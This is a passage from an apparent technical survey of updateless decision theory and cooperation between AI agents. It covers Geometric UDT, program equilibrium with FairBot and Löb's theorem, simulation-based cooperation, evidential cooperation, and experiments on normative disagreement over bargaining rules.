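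Critch's theorem addresses part of this argument, since it can be used to find good policies for agents with different priors. But each agent has to know the other's prior to calculate what a joint policy is worth to the other. Suppose the first agent wrongly assumes that the second also gives E a probability of 0.8. It sees no opportunity for a bet, so it maximizes the Nash product by choosing an even split. The second agent knows both priors, so it chooses the bet by the same rule. If E does not occur, the first agent claims half the unit and the second claims all of it, so they have a conflict even though they use the same rule to resolve conflicts.

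The agents could first try to learn one another's priors, perhaps by reading one another's programs. But what they learn is an observation, and an updateless agent wants to choose its response to an observation before making it. It has to make this choice using its own prior, so the difference in priors causes the same problem again. The agents might avoid this if their priors led them to similar ways of responding, but that would still require some of the agreement they lacked.

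Demski suggests that agents might instead construct their veil carefully. Each would use what it has learned to build a prior that accurately reflects the possibilities, then choose its policy from that prior. Veils built from experience of the same world are more likely to match than the priors the agents began with. He calls this only potentially helpful. The more an agent keeps of what it has learned, the fewer updateless bargains it can make. For example, an agent whose constructed prior includes the fact that Omega's coin landed tails will refuse to pay. Two agents could also decide to keep different information.

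Another option is to average the priors, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do for a society. An average behaves somewhat like Critch's weights, because updating it shifts belief towards whichever original prior predicts better, but it gives the better predictor's interests no extra weight. Averaging therefore removes the bets, but the agents have to know each other's priors and agree on how to weight them. Which prior an agent ought to start with is a further problem.

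### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies bargaining to disagreement within a single agent's prior. It makes concrete open-minded updatelessness, an approach for updateless agents that may have started with an inadequate prior. His example is a machine superintelligence whose builders know that human values are about either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. The machine will learn which within three seconds of starting. In rainbow world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. In puppy world, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to make, and rainbows 0.

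In a second version, both sets of values are what Diffractor named "nosy neighbours". If humans value puppies, they care just as much about puppies in the world where humans value rainbows, even though that world is not the real one, and the same goes for rainbows. Such concerns may sound odd, but someone who cares about patterns in an abstract mathematical structure already has values of this kind, since the structure exists in the same way whatever the physical world is like. Each policy has the following expected utility under the prior:

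| Policy | Ordinary values | Nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

UDT makes what humans turn out to value if its own values are ordinary, but always makes rainbows if they are nosy. With nosy values, always making rainbows is worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making what humans value is worth 100 in one case and 90 in the other, for an average of 95. The machine therefore makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies.

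Demski proposes that the agent treat the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a Nash bargain. Its disagreement point is the policy f₀ that an updateful agent would follow, and it chooses the policy f that maximises

Π (E[U | H, f] − E[U | H, f₀]),

where the product runs over the hypotheses H. Optionally, more probable hypotheses can count for more. The agent may then trade between hypotheses, but it may not sacrifice one of them as UDT does.

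In the nosy case, f₀ makes what humans value, so the disagreement point is 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis 90 below its disagreement point, so the rule excludes that policy. There is also nothing to trade, since each extra rainbow means fewer puppies, so the agent keeps to what f₀ provides. It could equally well make what humans don't value, because nosy values don't distinguish between the worlds.

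Trade would be possible if rainbows were easier to make in puppy world and puppies were easier to make in rainbow world. Suppose the machine can make 10 rainbows or 30 puppies in rainbow world, and 30 rainbows or 10 puppies in puppy world. The updateful policy then gives each hypothesis 10 of what it values. Making puppies in rainbow world and rainbows in puppy world gives each hypothesis 30, a gain of 20, so the product of the gains is 20 × 20 = 400.

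Since the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, it maximises expected utility under some prior, though perhaps not the agent's honest one. In the nosy case, this "fair" prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of about 47.4% instead of 50%. At that probability all four policies have an expected utility of about 94.7, so the agent's choice is optimal under the fair prior, but so are the other three.

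Comments on the post object that if neither hypothesis's values depend on which world is real, there seems to be no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski replies that this is right if an even mixture of puppies and rainbows is the best description of what humans want. If the probabilities instead express uncertainty about humans' true values, he wants a guarantee with respect to those values, whatever they are. His claim that Geometric UDT is known to be better by that standard is too strong. If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT's choice is worth 100. Geometric UDT does guarantee that its policy is at least as good as the updateful one under every hypothesis. That guarantee is reasonable to want from a powerful machine, but an agent that trusts its prior has to give up expected utility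 to get it.

Another commenter proposed a simpler fix, which is to give the machine the goal of matching the values it observes in its own world, so that nosy values never enter its calculations. This works if the builders are sure that human values are not nosy. Demski declines to simply rule out nosy hypotheses because he thinks human values may well be nosy.

A more technical comment points out that two losses multiply to a positive number. With ordinary values, making what humans don't value leaves the hypotheses 100 and 90 below the disagreement point, for a product of 9,000. The formula would rank this above f₀, which scores 0, even though it is worse under both hypotheses. The agent must therefore consider only policies that leave no hypothesis below the disagreement point, as is standard in bargaining theory.

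The product rule has more trouble when one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so both gains must be zero, which makes the whole product zero. In the nosy case, the puppy and rainbow hypotheses are already opposed in this way, apart from scale. This did no harm with only two hypotheses, but suppose a third values planting trees, which takes nothing away from puppies or rainbows. Planting trees is a Pareto improvement, but the product stays at zero, so the rule doesn't favour it. Breaking ties in favour of Pareto improvements would repair this case. But if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, there are no Pareto improvements. He suggests that the agent might then look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably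 includes human values.

### From hypotheses to agents

Geometric UDT resembles the joint-policy proposal with hypotheses in place of agents. It evaluates each hypothesis's utility assuming that hypothesis is true, just as Critch evaluates each party's utility under its own prior. It also specifies the disagreement point, which the proposal leaves open. An updateful disagreement point would be useful between agents because it excludes some threats. An updateful Alice doesn't hunt Bob down after a theft, so her threat to do so can't improve her bargaining position.

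The updateful policy is well defined for one agent because that agent controls all the actions. Several updateful agents still have to play a game, and in Chicken it isn't clear which of the three equilibria should be the disagreement point. Each driver would prefer the one in which it goes Straight. Unlike hypotheses, agents can lie about their utilities or walk away from a bargain. Each agent also has to carry out its own part of the bargain, whereas one program carries out a bargain between hypotheses. As with hypotheses, if any two members of a group have directly opposed interests, the Nash product gives the group no reason to make improvements for everyone else.

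An agent could instead use Geometric UDT privately, to bargain among its own hypotheses about the others. In the earlier example, a driver chooses between being Firm and being Yielding, and UDT recommends Firm if the opponent is Firm with a probability below 1/3. Being Yielding is worth 1 against a Firm opponent and 1.5 against a Yielding one, while being Firm is worth 0 and 2 respectively. Suppose the driver's updateful fallback is to be Yielding. Geometric UDT then rules out being Firm, however unlikely a Firm opponent is, because being Firm does worse than the fallback under that hypothesis. Two drivers who reason this way follow the coin and average 1.5 each, even if their priors are very different. But an opponent who knows that a driver reasons this way can safely be Firm and get 2.

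## How agents carry out the joint policy they chose

After the agents find the joint policy with the highest score, each still has to decide whether to play its part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four scoring rules select mutual cooperation if the disagreement point is mutual defection, but each player still gains 1 by defecting. Being updateless does not remove this incentive if one player's policy does not affect what the other does.

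A shared coin flip is enough to solve this problem in Chicken, where neither driver gains by ignoring it. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player is told. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, as *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out.

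Cooperation needs a link between one player's policy and the other's action, so that if one player had a policy of defecting, the other would defect too. Agents can create this link if they can read one another's programs. Without that ability, they may still be linked if they are similar enough that each agent's choice is evidence about the others' choices.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. Players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program receives the source code of the others and outputs an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

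*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against a constant defector.

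Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem about which payoffs programs can sustain. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to if it replies as well as possible to what they do. According to the theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can produce a list of payoffs if and only if the players could get those payoffs by randomising independently and every player gets at least its minimax payoff. To enforce the payoffs, each program plays its agreed part if the others' code matches the expected code, and otherwise helps hold the deviating player to its minimax payoff.

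The minimax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player gets 1 + 2q − p and the column player gets 1 + 2p − q. Programs can therefore enforce mutual cooperation, but they can also enforce an arrangement in which the column player always cooperates and the row player cooperates half the time, which gives the row player 2.5 and the column player 1. The agents still need a social choice rule, or some other method, to choose between these arrangements.

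CliqueBots are also very fragile. If two people write CliqueBots that differ by a single character, the programs defect against each other.

### Cooperation by proof

A program called FairBot cooperates with more kinds of opponents. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. An opponent therefore can't get 3 by defecting, so two FairBots that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium.

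It isn't obvious that two FairBots do cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They do, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and let □ again mean "there is a proof that". By construction, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, then so do A and B, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. This short argument is itself something the proof system can prove, so the system proves

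□C → C.

Löb's theorem states that a system such as standard arithmetic proves C whenever it proves □C → C. So C has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to □L → C:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove □L, and from L and □L together it can prove C. Hence □L → □C.
2. Since the system proves □C → C, it follows that □L → C.
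3. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so the system has just proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, □L is true, and step 2 gives C.

No step assumes that either FairBot cooperates, so the argument avoids the regress in which each must prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on. The two programs also don't need to have the same code.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks only proofs up to length k. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies still cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since written much of the theory of such bounded programs in a language that lets a computer check the proofs.

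The argument works for any joint policy f, not just mutual cooperation, including the lopsided arrangement worth 2.5 and 1. If each program plays its part of f when it can prove that the other will play its part, then "both play their parts of f" replaces C in the argument.

### Cooperation by simulation

It may be infeasible to prove things about a program that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network, the example Cooper and colleagues give. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that run each other this way never finish.

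Caspar Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and all the others in the chain then cooperate too. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets a payoff of 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.1, so its owner would do better to cooperate. The program responds only to its opponent's behaviour, so differences in code that don't affect behaviour don't prevent cooperation.

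With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. If ε is 0.05, this process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. The programs could each simulate one other player chosen at random, but in some games a program then can't determine whether the player it simulated defected unprovoked or to punish someone else.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, works like the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, which puts them in earlier rounds. It then responds to the history of their moves. The process ends because every simulation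 takes place in an earlier round than the program running it. If the programs don't store the results of their simulations, their expected running time can be infinite. If they store and reuse the results, and their response rules are quick to compute, the expected time grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

The shared numbers also allow correlated play. In Chicken, the programs can let a shared number decide which of them goes Straight and which swerves, depending on whether it is above or below one half. If a program uses private random numbers instead, the simulated history shows a special symbol in place of its move, and the others can punish it. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any payoffs that a lottery over joint actions can produce, provided every player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. Their theorem covers the drivers' coin, which Tennenholtz's version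 leaves out because it allows only independent randomisation. In the same year, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer obtained a full folk theorem by giving the players a common device that simulates their interaction.

Simulation is weaker when the agents don't share random bits. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, who gets double the amount and can either keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns the $4. A receiver that keeps everything a quarter of the time gets the money with probability 0.75 and then averages $3, so it expects $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if it always returned the $4. If the sender instead runs two independent simulations and requires the receiver to return the $4 in both, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns the receiver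 only about $1.69.

More simulations don't always help. Three pirates can share their plunder and get 10 gold pieces each, or the first can run off with 14 and leave the others nothing. The others can stop this only if both hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9. If their programs share random bits, they see the same simulated history and hire lawyers together. Otherwise they detect the theft independently, so one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't, which achieves nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, no simulation-based programs can make sharing an equilibrium without shared bits. Tennenholtz's code-comparing programs can, so simulation is more robust but gives up some equilibria. Exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain without shared bits is an open problem. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each payoff is a sum of separate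 contributions from each player's action, it can sustain any payoffs above the minimax that players can reach by randomising independently.

### The logical handshake

A logical handshake combines a social choice rule with this kind of verification. An agent with rule W does the following:

1. It inspects the other agents' programs to check that they use W and break ties in the same way.
2. It computes the joint policy f with the highest score.
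3. It tries to verify that every other agent will play its part of f.
4. If the checks succeed, it plays its own part.
5. If any check fails, it does something else, such as playing its part of a Nash equilibrium that W ranks highly.

Löb's theorem resolves the apparent circularity in step 3, where every agent is waiting for the same verification, as it does for FairBot. The agent has to verify a whole policy, not just one action, as in the earlier case of the two indivisible prizes.

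Agents don't always need to check that they share a rule for choosing joint policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that maximises the sum of utilities and one that maximises the Nash product both choose mutual cooperation, so a handshake that checked only their policies would succeed. A common rule matters in games like Chicken, where agents with different rules may look for proofs about different joint policies and find none.

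The choice of fallback in step 5 affects whether the handshake is stable. Suppose two drivers agree to let a coin decide who swerves, but the second driver swerves whenever the handshake fails. The first can then make the handshake fail on purpose, go Straight and get 2 instead of an expected 1.5. The fallback therefore must not reward an agent for causing the failure.

A handshake can also take place within part of a group. Suppose A, B and C can each contribute to a common project. Every contribution gives all three agents 1, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1.5 for itself. If A and B find that they share a rule but C does not use it, they can shake hands without C and act as a single player with four joint policies. Eight outcomes in a three-player game become a grid with four rows and two columns, with payoffs to A, B and C in that order:

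| A and B's joint policy | C contributes | C keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3.5 |
| Only A contributes | 2, 3.5, 2 | 1, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Only B contributes | 3.5, 2, 2 | 2.5, 1, 2.5 |
| Neither contributes | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

An agent that chooses alone gains 0.5 by keeping, so all three keep and get 1.5 each. If A and B choose together, they do best by both contributing, whatever C does. C still gains by keeping, so A and B get 2 each and C gets 3.5.

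All three are better off than without the coalition, but C gets the most and would lose 0.5 by joining. A and B could instead contribute only if C does. C would then get 3 by contributing and 1.5 by keeping, so it would join if it could read and respond to their policy. If it couldn't, it would keep, and A and B would get 1.5 each instead of the 2 they would get by contributing regardless of what C does.

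### What the handshake requires

All these methods require programs that others can read or run, and some assurance that the program an agent discloses is the one it will use. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, with more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

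Proof search requires further computation. To prove that another agent will play its part of f, an agent may have to prove that the other's search will end at f, and the search alone can be intractable. A handshake can therefore fail simply because the agents run out of time to find a proof. Demski wrote in 2019 that the existing models of how updateless agents could shake hands covered only special cases or made unrealistic assumptions. The bounded proofs and the simulation results have since weakened that criticism, but they still assume that agents have access to one another's programs.

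Demski also doubts that FairBot escapes the problems of repeated games. Logicians can work out what programs like FairBot do by going through imaginary rounds, in which □X counts as true if X held in every earlier round. No rounds come before the first, so every such statement counts as true there and FairBot cooperates. In later rounds it cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects forever, which is the strategy called Grim Trigger in repeated games. FairBot's actual move is the one it settles into over these rounds. Against a constant defector, it cooperates in the first imaginary round and defects in all the others, so it actually defects.

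On this reading, even an agent that reasons by proof learns from a kind of experience, and repeated games have bad equilibria as well as good ones. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two unbounded CupodBots defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Each defects exactly when it can prove that the other will, so by Löb's theorem both defect. In the imaginary rounds, each starts by defecting and never has a reason to stop. Demski offers the analogy as an intuition, not a proof, but the example does show that Löb's theorem leads to cooperation only when the programs are written to search for proofs of cooperation.

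### When choices are only evidence

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) considers agents that can't inspect or affect one another because they live in distant parts of a very large universe. The argument for cooperating with one's twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma still applies to such agents if they follow evidential decision theory, even when they aren't perfect twins. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better when r is above 75%.

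In Treutlein's model, there are n players, and each has a type that determines its values and its circumstances. A common prior gives the probability of each combination of types. Each player knows only its own type, t, and assigns probability p(t′ | t) to another player having type t′. If all players of a type act alike, a plan gives type t an expected utility of

EUₜ = u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t),

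where u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ does for one of type t under the plan, and the sum runs over all types. The formula assumes that utilities are sums of separate contributions from each player. It uses beliefs that the player has already updated on its own type, so the model is not fully updateless.

One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types. A cooperative action is worth 2 to each player of either type, while a selfish action is worth 3 to each player of the actor's own type and 0 to the rest. If the two types' choices always match and there is one other player, a player gets 2 + 2 = 4 from cooperating and an expected 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 from acting selfishly. With ten others, it gets 22 from cooperating and an expected 18 from acting selfishly. Compared with acting selfishly, cooperating means a player loses 1 from its own action but gains an expected 0.5 from each other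 player's action, so cooperating is better when there are at least three others, and in a very large universe the loss is negligible by comparison.

Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to describe stable outcomes. This is a probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action a player might take has the highest expected utility, given what taking it indicates about the others' actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the players almost certainly both cooperate, with a tiny chance that they both defect. A player's expected payoff is then 2 given that they cooperate and 1 given that they defect, so both cooperate in equilibrium. The tiny chance is needed because expected utility given an action is undefined if the action has probability zero. In the formal definition, this chance shrinks to zero in the limit.

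Treutlein generalises a folk theorem of Spohn's to show that any plan at least as good for every type as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if players can also choose how often to cooperate, these equilibria again include the arrangement worth 2.5 to one player and 1 to the other. Treutlein therefore concludes that the equilibrium concept does little to narrow down what agents should expect of one another. If the agents' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are the Nash equilibria.

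The agents thus need a rule for choosing a compromise here too. Treutlein shows that if each agent's options form a smooth region, agents that maximise different weighted sums of everyone's utilities fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Suppose one agent would give up 2 units of Alice's utility to gain 1 for Bob, and the other would give up only 1. They could then adjust their choices in opposite directions and make both Alice and Bob better off. One proposal for finding common weights is to rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance. In one of Treutlein's examples, this gives one player −1 and the other 3, although both would have got 0 without a compromise.

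He prefers the Nash product, with each type's prior probability as an exponent:

Π (EUₜ − dₜ)^p(t)

With these exponents, splitting a type into two identical ones doesn't change the outcome. If the disagreement point d is a Nash equilibrium, the outcome with the highest product is at least as good as d for every type, so it is also a dependency equilibrium. But since no bargaining takes place, it isn't clear what counts as disagreement. Treutlein considers basing the disagreement point on threats instead, and shows that this can give some players less than a Nash equilibrium would.

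In a model with two types of agent that can each spend resources on the other's goals, the gains from cooperation shrink as each type becomes less confident that the other exists. The gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability that the other type exists if utility grows with the square root of resources, and more slowly if utility grows logarithmically. Doubts about whether other players reason evidentially have a similar effect. In a large enough universe, such doubts do not rule out cooperation, but they lower the weight of types that a player considers less likely to reason as it does.

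Because the agents can't verify anything, they can also fail to coordinate. Suppose each of two players chooses a pair of payoffs, one for each player, that adds up to 1. Maximizing the Nash product gives each player a total of 1, which they can reach if both choose (0.5, 0.5), or if one chooses (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). If the first player chooses (2, −1) and the second chooses (0.5, 0.5), the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, and the second player would have been better off without the compromise. Treutlein expects this to be rare, because it requires both players' sets of best options to have straight sections with the same slope. His model also assumes that all players hold the same beliefs about how everyone acts, which he considers too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation leads them to those beliefs.

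Coalitions can also break up an evidential compromise. The outcome that maximizes the Nash product is sometimes one that a subgroup could improve on by compromising only among its own members. Whether any outcome is stable against such subgroups depends on how the remaining players would respond. If they would choose the Pareto-optimal plan that is worst for the subgroup, a stable outcome always exists in Treutlein's model. If they would go back to a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome may not exist, because cooperation between two players can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

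## Whether agents can come to share a rule for resolving conflicts

In games like Chicken, a logical handshake succeeds only if the agents find that they use the same social choice rule. StrivingForLegibility described this as agreement at the meta level. The agents must agree on more than the rule's name, which may be hard if they don't already agree.

### What the agreement must contain

Two agents that both maximise the Nash product can still choose different joint policies if they use different disagreement points. In the earlier example, joint policies A, B and C are worth (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). If the second agent takes the disagreement point to be (0, 0), it selects B. If the first agent counts its threat and uses (−1, −3), it selects a lottery with a 12.5% chance of A and B otherwise. The agents then carry out different joint policies one time in eight.

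Agents that both use equal gains can diverge in the same way if they measure utilities on different scales. The four rules differ in what the agents have to settle first:

| Rule | Needs a disagreement point | Needs a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No |
| Equal gains | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four rules has at least one of these two requirements. Kalai–Smorodinsky also requires the agents to agree on the most each of them could hope to get. Every rule needs a tie-breaker, and the agents have to know one another's priors. Agents that share all this have something close to a common program for choosing joint policies. Most of these details also affect who gets what, so the agents could fight over them.

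### Why agreeing to be fair is not enough

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines how far two widely accepted requirements can help agents agree on a rule. The chosen outcome should be Pareto-optimal, and the rule should be impartial, meaning it would give the same score if the players swapped payoffs.

These requirements rule out some outcomes. Suppose the players can coordinate on either (15, 10) or (1, 11). An impartial rule scores (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10), so it can't rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). But this argument assumes that the players' utilities are on a common scale. If we multiply the second player's utilities by 100, the options become (15, 1000) and (1, 1100), and the second has the higher unweighted sum.

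In symmetric games like Chicken, an impartial rule gives no grounds for favouring either player, and a fair coin is the obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues claim that every impartial rule recommends the coin. This is slightly too strong, because the unweighted sum of the players' expected payoffs is the same whether they flip the coin or simply choose one player's preferred outcome.

Asymmetric games are harder. In one of their examples, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they go to the same one:

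| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum selects Bach, with a total of 5 instead of 4. Equal gains selects Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky both select a fair coin flip between the concerts, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). All four rules are impartial, and all these outcomes are Pareto-optimal. If one player follows the sum and the other follows equal gains, they always go to different concerts and both get 0. If one follows the sum and the other follows the coin, they meet half the time and get 2 and 0.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of conflict normative disagreement.

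### Principals who choose separately

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and one of Stastny's co-authors, has analysed what could cause such disagreements when people or companies ("principals") deploy AI systems to act for them. He treats each principal's choice of agent as a move in a game between the principals.

Suppose each principal chooses a rule for an agent that will play the concert game. If both choose the sum, they get 4 and 1. If both choose equal gains, they get 2 each. If one chooses each rule, they get nothing. The principals are therefore playing the concert game themselves, with rules in place of concerts. Both matching outcomes are again equilibria, and the principals disagree about which is better.

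Repeated games have even more equilibria. In Clifton's lopsided version of Chicken, the first player gets 5 and the second −1 when the first has its way, and they get −1.5 and 2 when the second does. Taking turns gives them averages of 1.75 and 0.5. If the second has its way twelve times for every seven times the first does, each averages about 0.9. Their combined payoff is highest if the first always has its way. By the folk theorems, each of these three arrangements can be an equilibrium if the players punish departures from it. The second player might demand more than any of them gives it, because it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it.

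Agreeing on a rule doesn't fully solve this equilibrium selection problem, because the principals still need a tie-breaker, for example to decide whose agent goes first.

Clifton also describes a prior selection problem, which he illustrates with a threat. Suppose the target loses 30 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. It can't tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, so it gives in only if it thinks the probability of this is above 30%. A threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in. If the threatener assumes that the target's probability is 40% when it is actually 20%, it makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out. If both used the same probability, either the target would give in or the threatener would not make the threat.

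The principals could try to prevent this by designing their agents to form the same probabilities from the same public evidence. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities wouldn't work well, since the target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that the principals could instead agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and have the agents use whichever probability fits best.

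A commenter objected that principals who can coordinate this closely might as well build one agent. Others replied that several agents avoid a single point of failure and a concentration of power, and that principals might agree on a short procedure for high-stakes encounters even if they couldn't agree on everything. These replies seem right, but they make the solution depend on negotiations before the agents exist, so agents with unconnected origins would need a different one.

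### Experiments on normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when independently trained agents meet. They used small neural networks and simpler policies in four two-player games. Two of these, the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game and an asymmetric version of the Coin Game.

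In the asymmetric Coin Game, two players move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, which benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The players' total payoff is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin. A rule that values the total payoff but also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

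One of the training methods, a version of tit-for-tat, produces one policy that cooperates by maximising a given rule and another that punishes defectors. The other method, LOLA, doesn't use an explicit rule and trains each agent to account for how its opponent will learn. Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, for a failure to cooperate, to 1, for an outcome that was optimal under at least one of the rules in the experiment.

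In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, their scores were a little lower when they had the same rule and much lower when they had different ones. LOLA agents had trouble in the concert game even though nobody had given them a rule, because separate training runs settled on different concerts.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, pairs of tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both used the sum and 0.95 when both used the inequality-averse rule. When the first player used the sum and the second used the inequality-averse rule, the score fell to 0.12. With the rules swapped, it was 0.92, so different rules do not always lead to conflict. This would make sense if the first player is the one who benefits more from Cooperation coins. A first player that uses the sum would then treat the second player's Disagreement coins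 as defection and punish it, while an inequality-averse first player would tolerate them.

Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents, which could follow either rule. Such an agent starts with one rule. If its opponent departs from that rule but follows the other, the agent picks a rule again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither rule. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, replacing the second player with a flexible agent raised the score to 0.69, and replacing the first raised it to 0.91. Two flexible agents also scored 0.91. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only if they had no rule in common.

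The drawback of flexibility is that others can exploit it. An agent that accepts either rule ends up following the inequality-averse one if its opponent accepts nothing else. This follows partly from the definition of an equilibrium. Suppose the first player in the concert game uses a policy from an equilibrium that selects Bach, and the second uses one from an equilibrium that selects Stravinsky. The first can't average more than 2, because that is the most it can get against the second's equilibrium policy. By the same reasoning, the second can't average more than 1. A policy that gave a stubborn opponent more than these limits would give it a reason to be stubborn.

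These early results from 2021 come from tiny games with two rules and players that knew each other's payoffs. The procedure for switching between rules was written by hand. As a next step, Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about the axioms behind different bargaining rules.

### Bargaining over the rule

Economists had already studied negotiations between people who favour different rules. According to Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, the first model of this came from van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. His procedure for two agents works as follows:

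1. Each agent names a bargaining rule.
2. Each agent applies its rule to the available payoffs and demands what the rule gives it.
3. The agents discard every option that gives either of them more than it demanded.
4. They apply the same two rules to the remaining options and make new demands, and so on.

Suppose that, in the example with A, B and C, the first agent names Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second names the Nash product. The first demands 6.52 and the second demands 3. No joint policy gives them both amounts, so they discard every joint policy that gives either agent more than it demanded. This lowers the first agent's maximum from 10 to 6.52 and the second agent's from 4 to 3. Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on these maximums, so the first agent's demand falls to about 6.20, then 6.08, and approaches 6. Removing other options doesn't change the Nash product's choice, so it selects B at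 every stage and the second agent keeps demanding 3. The outcome therefore approaches B.

The same reasoning shows why both agents naming the Nash product is an equilibrium. An agent that names it never has to lower its demand, because B remains available if the other agent demands more than its own Nash payoff, and the two demands are compatible if the other demands less. Either way, the first agent gets its Nash payoff, and since B is Pareto-optimal, the other can't then get more than its own. Other rules lack this guarantee. If both agents named Kalai–Smorodinsky here, the second would get 2.61 and could raise this to 3 by naming the Nash product. Van Damme proved that the Nash product is the only rule in equilibrium in every bargaining problem of this kind.

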